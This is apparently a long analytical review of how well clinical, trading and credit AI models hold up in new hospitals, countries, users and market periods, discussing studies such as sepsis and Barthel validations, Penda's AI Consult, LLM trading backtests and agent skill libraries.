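The definition of sepsis affects the model's measured performance about as much as the hospital does. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and scored it against three standard definitions. Its c-statistic was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition, a range almost as wide as the one between the four health systems. Performance also varied by ward. For sepsis within eight hours, under the definition used to train the model, the c-statistic was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. A buyer would need to know which definition and ward a reported 0.94 came from before expecting a similar result.

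By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The studies show how well the model ranks patients at particular hospitals, but not that its alerts save lives.

### From veterans to nursing homes

The Computational Barthel Index Tool predicts whether someone will need help with nine everyday activities, such as bathing, eating and walking. Its developers trained it on US Department of Veterans Affairs patients, 97% of whom were men. Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, 2026) applied it to 843,836 nursing home residents, 60% of whom were women. The residents were also about eight years older and much more dependent, with an average Barthel score (a measure of independence) of 33, compared with 49 among the veterans.

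The tool comes in two versions. The table shows c-statistics, averaged over the nine activities, for the version that doesn't use an earlier assessment of what the person can do.

| Time of prediction | Original VA patients | Nursing homes, tool unchanged | Nursing homes, tool adapted | Nursing homes, tool rebuilt from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| 3 months ahead | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
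| 6 months ahead | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| 12 months ahead | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.682 |

Adapting the tool with local data recovered about half of the loss for current status and about two-thirds for the later predictions. A tool rebuilt on nursing home data (last column) involves no transfer, but it still scores below the original. So roughly a third of the 12-month loss seems unrelated to transfer. The residents may be harder to tell apart, or their records may be less informative.

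The results don't suggest that the change from men to women explains the rest of the lost accuracy. In the nursing homes, the unchanged tool scored 0.695 for men and 0.687 for women on current status. It had lost about as much accuracy among men, the group it was trained on, as among women. Reweighting the veterans' results to match the share of women, as the transport formula would suggest, therefore could not have predicted the loss. Ngana and colleagues point to differences in how the two systems select patients, code diagnoses and measure abilities, though they can't say how much each contributed.

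The tool's probabilities also became less accurate. At 12 months, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency was 36 percentage points, and the tool flagged only 34% of the people who needed help. Ngana and colleagues write that the plotted predictions still lay reasonably close to the observed rates, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large. Their adaptation figures measure how well the tool ranks people, so a nursing home that wanted to use the probabilities to plan staffing would have to check their accuracy separately.

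The other version of the tool, which does use an earlier assessment, scored 0.735 at 12 months unchanged and 0.960 after adaptation. The adapted score was far above the 0.772 the tool had achieved on the veterans it was built for, and the adapted tool predicted abilities a year ahead as well as it predicted current ones. Ngana and colleagues suggest this is because earlier abilities strongly predict later ones, but the original tool also had that information. The rebuilt version reached 0.960 as well, so the way the researchers prepared the nursing home data may have made the task too easy. They included only people with at least three consecutive years of assessments, which leaves out residents who died or went home sooner. Until someone repeats the result on other data, the first version's results are a safer basis for judging what adaptation can do.

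### From American to Pakistani records

Predictive models mostly read coded data, such as diagnoses and test results. Language models can also read doctors' notes, which differ between countries in style, abbreviations and common diseases. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on notes from Shaukat Khanum, a network of cancer hospitals in Pakistan. Six clinical experts labelled 200 notes by hand. Four of the models were small medical models with 107 to 354 million parameters. The researchers trained each of these for the task twice, once on public American notes and once on 120 of the Pakistani notes.

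In the main task, a model had to mark every problem, test and treatment in a note. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | Trained on US notes, tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani notes, tested on US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
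| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Every model lost at least 15 points when used in Pakistan, and local training recovered most of the loss. The drop was larger in question answering, where BioBERT's answers scored 0.91 for overlap with the reference wording on American notes but 0.28 on Pakistani ones. Local training raised the Pakistani score to 0.78. This is encouraging for hospitals with little money, since 120 labelled notes and an hour or two of computing made a large difference.

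The last column shows that the models trained in Pakistan did badly on American notes, so local training had changed where they worked well but did not make them work more widely. A hospital group with sites in both countries would need two versions, or one trained on both kinds of note.

Some of the loss may come from the labels. Different teams labeled the American and Pakistani notes, and they may have disagreed about, for example, whether to mark "severe chest pain" or only "chest pain" as the problem. A model that had learned the American convention would lose points on the Pakistani notes even if it understood them, and local training would then teach it the local convention. The study can't separate the effect of differences in labeling from a real failure to understand the notes.

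The fifth model, GPT-3.5, had no special training and, unlike the other four, scored higher on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the American ones (0.77). Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training made it more robust. The comparison with the medical models is doubtful, however, because GPT-3.5's recall equals its accuracy in every test and the other models' does not, which suggests that the researchers calculated its scores differently. GPT-3.5 also dates from 2022, and none of the five models was making decisions about patients. The study therefore doesn't show whether a current agent would give sound advice in a Lahore hospital, or whether it would need local training.

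The language of a question can change the quality of a chatbot's advice. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, one of which asked three chatbots about mild cognitive impairment in English and Chinese. Raters judged the English answers on treatment more accurate. Another study used brain scans to predict scores on a standard memory and thinking test. The model explained 90% of the variation in scores in the dataset its developers used to build it, and 25% in an outside dataset. None of the 11 studies tested a system prospectively in patient care.

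Training a model on millions of records doesn't remove the need for such tests. Some newer systems simulate a patient's possible futures, one diagnosis or prescription at a time. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the system reports a 60% risk. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) points out that the share of simulations may not match the share of real patients who return. The simulations reflect the hospitals that supplied the records, so if those hospitals readmit people readily, the figure may be too high for a hospital that treats similar patients at home.

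### The same patient with a different user

A system can also fail when the patient stays the same but the user changes. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2025) tested this with 1,298 members of the British public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave each participant written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from caring for oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

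| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group. Many left out details the model needed, and they often failed to pick out a relevant condition from the model's suggestions. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

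The transport formula doesn't help here, because each scenario described the same patient to the model and to the participant. The difference lay in how much of the description participants gave the model and how much of its answer they used in their final decision. A doctor using the same model would probably report more of the relevant symptoms and reject more of the bad suggestions. So a high score for a model tested alone doesn't justify its use by the public, but doctors might still use a model well even if the public scores poorly with it.

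The experiment is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less calmly. All three models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. A test that gives the model a complete description can't measure that improvement.

Professional users also differ from one another. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched the literature up to April 2025 and found only four studies of language models in live clinical work. In one, 162 American clinicians received draft replies to their patients' messages. The researchers asked the clinicians whether they would recommend the tool and scored the answers from −100 to 100. The score was 71 among primary care pharmacists and −60 among primary care nurses. In digestive and liver medicine, it was 50 among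 nurses and −19 among doctors. A hospital deciding whether to give the tool to its nurses would have learned almost nothing from the average across all these users.

Another of the four studies randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to a nurse alone or a nurse with a language model. Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases with the model and 14.4% without it. The developers had trained the model on information specific to the site, such as where to go and whom to see, so another hospital would have to supply its own information before it could expect the same result. The improvement was in reception work and is not evidence that the model can help with diagnosis.

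### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

AI Consult gives medical advice to clinicians in Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the record while the clinician fills it in. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow means a minor concern, and red means the clinician should look again before going on, but the clinician makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 25 would have one with it.

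Fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean healthier patients. When Penda followed patients up, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain that difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so detecting a benefit would require a much larger study or one confined to serious illness. The tool may also have improved record-keeping, because a clinician who is prompted to write down a symptom looks more careful to a doctor who later reads only the record.

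The result depended on conditions at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Penda had adapted the tool's instructions to Kenyan guidelines and diseases, and its staff coached clinicians who were ignoring the red warnings. The clinics rely heavily on clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and may gain more from a second opinion. The study supports using this version of the tool in Penda's clinics, with that coaching. It doesn't support using it in a London hospital, where the patients, staff and likely errors all differ, or in a rural Kenyan clinic without Penda's electronic records. It also doesn't support removing the clinician, because the study measured what clinicians and the tool achieved together.

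### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system run by the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system asks the patient about their health, checks the prescription and either renews it or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system may renew drugs in that class by itself.

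Evidence about the other systems applies only partly to Doctronic's. Its system depends on medical histories, as the sepsis and Barthel models do, so missing tests and local coding habits could cause errors there too. But the drop in those models' performance can't be used to estimate its error rate, because ranking patients by risk is a different task from deciding whether to renew a drug. The Oxford experiment is relevant because Doctronic's system relies on patients to answer its questions, and they may not mention a new symptom. Penda's results are the least applicable, because clinicians in Nairobi could ignore bad advice, whereas in Utah a wrong renewal can go straight to the pharmacy once the review period is over.

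Doctronic has reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure performance on prescription renewals. An urgent care patient has a new complaint, such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does. Someone whose kidneys have since weakened may need a lower dose. A woman who has become pregnant should generally stop taking an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. In both cases the prescription was right when it was written, but the system has to detect that the patient has changed.

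The 250 reviews are a more direct test, since they cover real renewals in the state where the system will work. Suppose that doctors find no dangerous errors in a class. With *n* reviews and no errors, the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 250 reviews, *p* is about 1.2%, so a class could pass with a perfect record and still produce as many as 12 dangerous renewals per thousand. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show it.

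The reviews are also counted by drug class, and a class can contain both very common and rarely used drugs. If one drug accounts for 2% of the renewals in its class, doctors will review about five of its renewals before the system starts to work alone. They may see no pregnant patients. Reviewing a set number of renewals for each drug, with extra reviews for patients whose health has changed since the last prescription, would take longer but would test the cases where a routine renewal is most likely to do harm.

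## Do results from trading and credit agents hold in other markets and periods?

Some financial agents already act without a person approving each decision, as Doctronic's system may do in Utah. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that by September 2026 Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents can trade. They add that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Banks and investment funds are more cautious. They use language models to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, while people keep control of trades with real money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

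Most published trading agents are research prototypes. FinMem gives a language model a memory of past market events, FinAgent adds tools and reads price charts, and TradingAgents divides the work among models that act as analysts, traders and risk managers. Wang and Saxena checked the released code of seven academic designs and found none that could place an order. The evidence for such agents is usually a backtest, which simulates the trades an agent would have made at past prices. A backtest covers particular stocks over a particular period, so using the agent next year applies the result outside the setting where it was tested, even if the stocks stay the same.

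### Why a good backtest may not repeat

A strategy can do well in a backtest and fail later because the language model's training data covered the test period, because the researchers kept the best of many attempts, or because a regime (a period in which a market or economy behaves in a broadly stable way) ended. Each cause needs its own check. Testing an agent on months after its training data ended addresses the first cause but not the second. Running the same agent five times shows how much its results vary by chance but doesn't correct for having picked that agent as the best of 50.

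Published studies rarely make all these checks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 of them in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory could matter, 11 reported nothing about what the model might have known of the test period. The reviewers found no study that corrected its results for the number of strategies tried. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. The number of studies reporting results for more than one market regime is four in the review's text but six in its table. Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so these counts aren't estimates of how common the gaps are in the whole field.

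The data in a backtest can also leak future information. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy a share after good news about the company's profits, and bet against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he matched them by the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07%. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Matching by date had let the rule trade on them at a closing price set before the news was out.

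The choice of stocks can also bring information about the future into a test. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large in 2026, but nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would still be large. An equal investment in each of the 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

### The best of 100 strategies without skill

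Selection can produce an impressive result even when the data contain no leak. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate with 16% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Suppose that researchers test 100 strategies over five years and that none has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The measured ratios will still scatter around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.45. On average, the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy is therefore:

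$$E[\text{best}] \approx \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.1$$

There is a 72% chance that at least one of the 100 strategies scores above 1, compared with 1.3% for a single skill-less strategy chosen in advance. The table gives the expected best Sharpe ratio for other numbers of strategies and test lengths.

| Skill-less strategies tried | Six months | One year | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
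| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The calculation assumes that returns are roughly normal, have constant volatility, and are independent from one day to the next and between strategies. The last assumption is often false, because 100 versions of the same prompt will buy many of the same stocks. If every pair of strategies had a correlation of 0.5, the five-year figure would fall from 1.1 to about 0.8. An investor would still need to know how many versions the developers tried, which can't be learned from a report on the best one alone.

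### Published strategies in longer tests

FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.7 from trading Tesla shares for about six months. By the same arithmetic, the best of about 20 strategies with no skill would do as well on average. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers also chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. The result may reflect skill, but a six-month test on one stock can't rule out luck.

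*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a testing framework called FINSABER to check whether such results last. The first test repeated the original conditions, trading Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023. Even in this period, FinMem's advantage shrank on Tesla, and it trailed the share on Microsoft. Its developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla while the share lost 20%, but in the rerun it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On Microsoft, it gained 13% with GPT-4o and lost 7% with GPT-4o-mini, while the share gained 21%.

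The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024, or to as much of that period as each share had been trading. On Tesla, both agents still earned higher raw returns than an investor who bought the share and held it. FinAgent earned 60% a year, FinMem 42% and the investor 38%. But FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was lower than the investor's (0.55 against 0.63). On Netflix, buying and holding earned 24% a year, FinAgent 17% and FinMem 13%.

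All four companies are famous partly because their shares rose, so Li, Kim and colleagues also drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. They compared the agents with buying and holding, traditional trading rules, and statistical models such as ARIMA, which forecasts a price from its own past values. The table shows average Sharpe ratios for two ways of choosing stocks.

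| Stocks chosen | Buy and hold | ARIMA | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| By recent price gains | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Neither agent showed statistically significant skill after the researchers adjusted for its exposure to the market. FinAgent still earned the highest raw return on stocks with recent gains, 14.0% a year compared with 9.9% for buying and holding. It may be able to follow a strong trend, but the estimate of its skill on those stocks was too uncertain to confirm this.

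Li, Kim and colleagues compared years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20% with years when it lost at least 20%. In the rising years, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In the falling years, buying and holding averaged −0.28, FinAgent −0.38 and FinMem −0.97. They conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

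The conclusion about falling markets has weak support because it seems to rest on one financial crisis, even though the agents traded many stocks. By this definition, 2008 appears to be the only falling year from 2004 to 2023, since the index lost slightly less than 20% in 2022. The agents also traded each stock separately, whereas a real investor would want them to manage a whole portfolio. However, they did poorly even though GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of these years, which should have helped them.

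### What the model had already read

An agent that trades Nvidia shares in a backtest of 2023 may have learned in training that the shares soared that year. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect by running five agents, including FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their returns in the middle half of 2021 and the second half of 2024. NASDAQ-100 stocks rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one.

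Xu and colleagues warn that a drop in returns after the cutoff can't by itself prove memorization, because market conditions also change. Two half-years with the same overall gain can differ in which shares rose and how smoothly. All five agents traded the same two half-years, so despite the many trades, the experiment compares only one pair of periods. The paper's introduction also overstates the drop when it calls the later returns a "statistical zero", since an agent that loses 72% of a positive return still makes a profit.

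Another of their experiments isolates the effect better because it changes a model's training data while keeping the test period fixed. They trained two small models further on data from 2020 to 2022 about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which that data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. On data the models hadn't seen, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its previous level. Training on a period can therefore raise a model's score on that period while lowering its accuracy on unseen data. The experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's earlier profit came from memory, since developers rarely train a general model so heavily on 30 companies.

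Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones. The agents kept between 69% and 82% of their predictions. They may have been relying on memorized information, but some predictions should survive such a change, because an agent with several reasons to buy a share can sensibly still buy it after losing one.

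More recent models have also memorized market history. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

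### Newer models in rising and falling markets

Luna's recall of 2022 did not make it skilled at trading in that year's market. Wang tested Luna and five other models over three periods, in 91 runs. In "blind" runs, he hid the dates and replaced company names with codes to make recall harder. The next table shows each model's average return in the blind runs.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Worst to best model | Trend-following rule | Average share of money in stocks |
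|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022 (falling) | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020 (crash and recovery) | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

In 2022, every model lost less than the market on average. This seems to contradict the finding that agents are too aggressive when prices fall, but the two studies tested different designs. Wang's agents managed a whole portfolio and kept about half their money in cash, and a half-invested portfolio loses about half as much when the market falls. They handled the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak on 19 February, 14% at the bottom on 23 March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A test on 2022 alone would therefore make the agents look prudent, because it would miss that they sold near the bottom in 2020.

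Wang separated skill from exposure by estimating how much of each return came from the general market and from three broad styles, such as owning growth companies or recent winners. The remainder is called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

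In two of the periods, the trend-following rule in the table earned more than any model, but it was also the best of five traditional rules. Another of the five, which buys shares that have just risen above their highest price of the previous 20 days, lost 6.5% in 2026. Choosing trend following now because it earned the most would repeat the selection error.

Market and style exposure can also explain returns that look like skill. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which ten models traded Chinese shares from the start of 2024. Five beat the market index, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of market and style exposure, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a total alpha of 0.2%, and the other nine had negative alphas. An investor who copied Qwen's portfolio would mostly have been betting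 that the same styles would keep doing well.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including some of the strongest current ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on research rather than daily trading. Each model wrote programs to rank 3,042 Chinese shares. It could try up to five on data from 2022 and 2023 before submitting one, which the researchers then ran on data from 2024. They repeated this with different amounts of reasoning, for 38 configurations in all. Thirteen made money in 2024, and one beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points. A single narrow win among 38 configurations gives no reason to expect the same configuration to beat the market again.

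GPT-6 Astra's best-scoring program shows how a trading rule can depend on the market conditions in which the model developed it. Astra's programs had lost money in both 2022 and 2023, so it added a rule to hold cash unless the typical share had risen over both the past five and the past 20 trading days. The rule helped in early 2024, when the market fell by almost 30% and the program lost less than 2%. But it then kept the program in cash for much of the recovery, so the program captured only 16% of the rebound. The program finished the year up 10.7%, compared with 17.0% for the market.

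Tuning on past data also raised the models' scores less in the new year. Letting a model revise its program, instead of submitting its first attempt, raised its average score by 10.4 points on the research years and 5.7 on 2024. The models had no access to 2024 prices during their research, but their training data probably covered that year, so even their 2024 scores may be too high. Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, lists its own trading strategy on the public leaderboard.

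### Trading in live markets

A live test prevents an agent from relying on remembered prices, because future prices are not yet known. But live tests have to run in real time, so most are short.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trade 17 American stocks and six cryptocurrencies at live prices with simulated money for 30 days in April and May 2026. Among the agents with an extended set of tools, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 21 times, while the ranking by how well they used their tools never changed. Grok-4.20 earned the highest return in this group despite having the lowest score for tool use. A month was too short to rank the models reliably by return, but long enough to measure some of their working habits.

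Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the start-up Nof1, uses real-time prices and gives each model $10,000. The first contest, in late 2025, lasted just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that two Chinese models, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, had doubled their money by 27 October. About a week later, they finished with gains of 22% and 5%, and the other four models had lost between 31% and 63%. In a later round on American technology stocks, eight models entered four two-week contests, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard. Business Standard also cites a count of 11 such arenas. Each had at least one profitable model that a company could advertise, but the median model made money in only two.

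*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest live record, covering two groups of agents at DX Research Group, a company that runs trading agents. In February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts traded 12 "memecoins", which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies, with real money in a 21-day contest. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and 16% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the contest regularly eliminated the weakest coin, so these losses are a poor guide to how agents would do with ordinary shares. The accounts all ran on the same language model, and 1,544 of them once bought the same coin within an hour, so they can't be treated as thousands of independent tests.

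The second group of agents traded for 69 days from June 2026, mostly with simulated money, in contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed funds. At one common fee rate, the group had lost $217,000 by late July. Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with human customers of the same exchange over four days in August. The agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, while 50% of the humans' trades made money.

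That difference is less certain than it looks. If the 353 trades were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But trades on the same day rise and fall together, and Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this makes such margins about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected margin would be about 13 points, which is wide enough to include 50%. The humans also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. The gap was wider over a week, when 15% of the agents were ahead compared with 53% of the human accounts, but a week is also a short test.

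The agents' borrowing is a clearer example of a rule carried into conditions it didn't suit. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions by how volatile the market had been and found that the typical agent took a position five times the size of its own stake in every group, even though volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. With that much borrowing, a 4% move against the agent costs it 20% of its stake, and a 20% move costs it everything. DX Research Group's own trading simulator forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile, and it did so about twice as late as the real exchange would have. A user's setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed, so a more capable language model might have made the same mistake.

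### When a lending model meets a new regime or country

Trading agents learn within days whether a price moved in their favor, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether borrowers repay. By then it may have approved thousands more loans under the same rule. The lender described in the opening section, which used a fixed credit cut-off, lost money when the economy worsened. A lender that charges each borrower according to risk has a similar problem.

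Suppose that a lender loses 60 on every loan of 100 that defaults. To break even, it must charge a margin *m* that covers those losses when a share *p* of borrowers defaults:

$$m = 60 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the odds of default. In a recession, the odds might double for everyone (the figures are invented). The model still ranks borrowers correctly, but every price is wrong:

| Predicted default rate | Margin charged per 100 lent | Actual default rate | Average loss per 100 lent |
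|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 18.2% | 5.5 |
| 20% | 15.0 | 33.3% | 10.0 |

The riskiest borrowers cause the largest losses, although they pay the highest margins. A lender that hasn't changed its model may do even worse if other lenders react sooner by raising prices or turning people away, because the borrowers they reject then go to that lender.

If the recession has doubled every borrower's odds of default, the lender can correct the model by doubling its predicted odds. That correction won't work if the recession has changed which characteristics predict default. A steady job in a hotel, for example, may have predicted repayment for ten years and then predicted default when a pandemic closed the hotels. Adding the unemployment rate to the model helps only if the data contain enough changes in unemployment to learn from. A million loans from one recession provide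 plenty of evidence about borrowers, but they still cover only one recession, much as the FINSABER data include only one crash as large as 2008's.

Moving a credit model to another country can change what its inputs mean. An empty file is a good sign if credit bureaus record only missed payments, but it gives no evidence of how a person handles debt if they also record loans repaid on time. A model trained where bureaus record only missed payments could therefore give excellent scores to newcomers to credit in a country that records both. The lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it lowers its cut-off abroad, it applies the model to borrowers unlike any in its data. The transport formula can't be used for them because their outcomes were never observed, as with patients over 85 in a trial that enrolled none.

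Zillow's home-buying business failed in a similar way. The American property company used a model to forecast what houses would sell for some months later, and the forecasts helped set its offers. In November 2021, it announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. The company said house prices had been much harder to forecast than it had anticipated. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high, which may have added to the loss. Zillow also had a backlog of renovations, so the forecasts weren't its only problem.

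Zillow used a predictive model, not an agent, and its losses can't be used to estimate how often a lending agent would misprice a loan. The trading tests can't be used for this either, because none includes a lending decision, and Mishra's work on credit cut-offs uses a simulated inventory instead of real loans. A direct test would give an agent a lender's existing rules, along with loan applications from before a recession or from another country. Researchers would need to know which loans later defaulted, and would check whether the agent noticed that the rules came from a different setting before using them to set a price.

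## Which safeguards inside an agent reduce wrong transfers?

A developer can use five safeguards to stop a lending agent from pricing loans with another country's rules. The developer can label the rules with where they apply, have the agent ask where the borrower lives, have a separate program check the price before the agent makes an offer, let the agent decline to set a price, and have a loan officer review the result. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards in medicine, but they usually counted errors of every kind, so readers have to infer the effect on wrong transfers.

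### Limits that the agent never reads

Developers often give agents written procedures, called skills, for jobs such as comparing gene activity or drafting a clinical report. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills that their company, K-Dense, maintains. At first, an agent sees only each skill's name and a description of about 50 words, which saves space. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the agent opens that skill's instruction file, which may point to further documents.

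An agent reads a limit in its instruction file before it does the work. Kassis and colleagues searched all 163 files for limits on a skill's use, checked the results by hand and confirmed an explicit limit in 10, including 5 of the 9 for clinical, regulatory and translational work. The true number may be higher, because the search could have missed unusual wording. Many more files (104) have a section on when to use the skill, but an agent can't tell from a list of suitable tasks when to stop.

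The library's general description, its README page, rules out using whole groups of skills for certain decisions. For example, it says the healthcare AI skills are for testing systems on past data, not for diagnosing or treating individual patients. People may read that page when they browse the library, but the agent loads the instruction file instead. If a hospital engineer installs one skill by name, the engineer and the agent may both miss the limit.

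Copying the limit into each instruction file would easily solve that problem. We don't know whether agents would then obey it, because Kassis and colleagues didn't test how the library affects an agent's work. The limits they quote restrict the purpose of a skill, as in "not for clinical use". Preventing a wrong transfer usually requires a more specific limit, such as "tested only in patients under 65", and the agent must then find out the patient's age.

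### Asking for the missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect that a question lacks facts they need. The study, which Zitnik Lab announced in August 2026, covers 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the researchers know exactly which facts are missing, and the model can request them one at a time before it answers.

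They measure the gap by *k*, the number of missing facts a model may need to settle the answer. Suppose a drug suits only patients who are under 65 and have healthy kidneys. If a question mentions neither age nor kidneys, *k* is 2. A model that recommends the drug after learning only that the patient is 50 has stopped too early, because it hasn't asked about the kidneys.

Models often misjudged what information was missing. In the logic problems, they classed an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model requested exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three, and telling them how many were missing helped only a little. The models solved the logic problems when they received all the missing facts,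 so their difficulty was in working out what to ask for.

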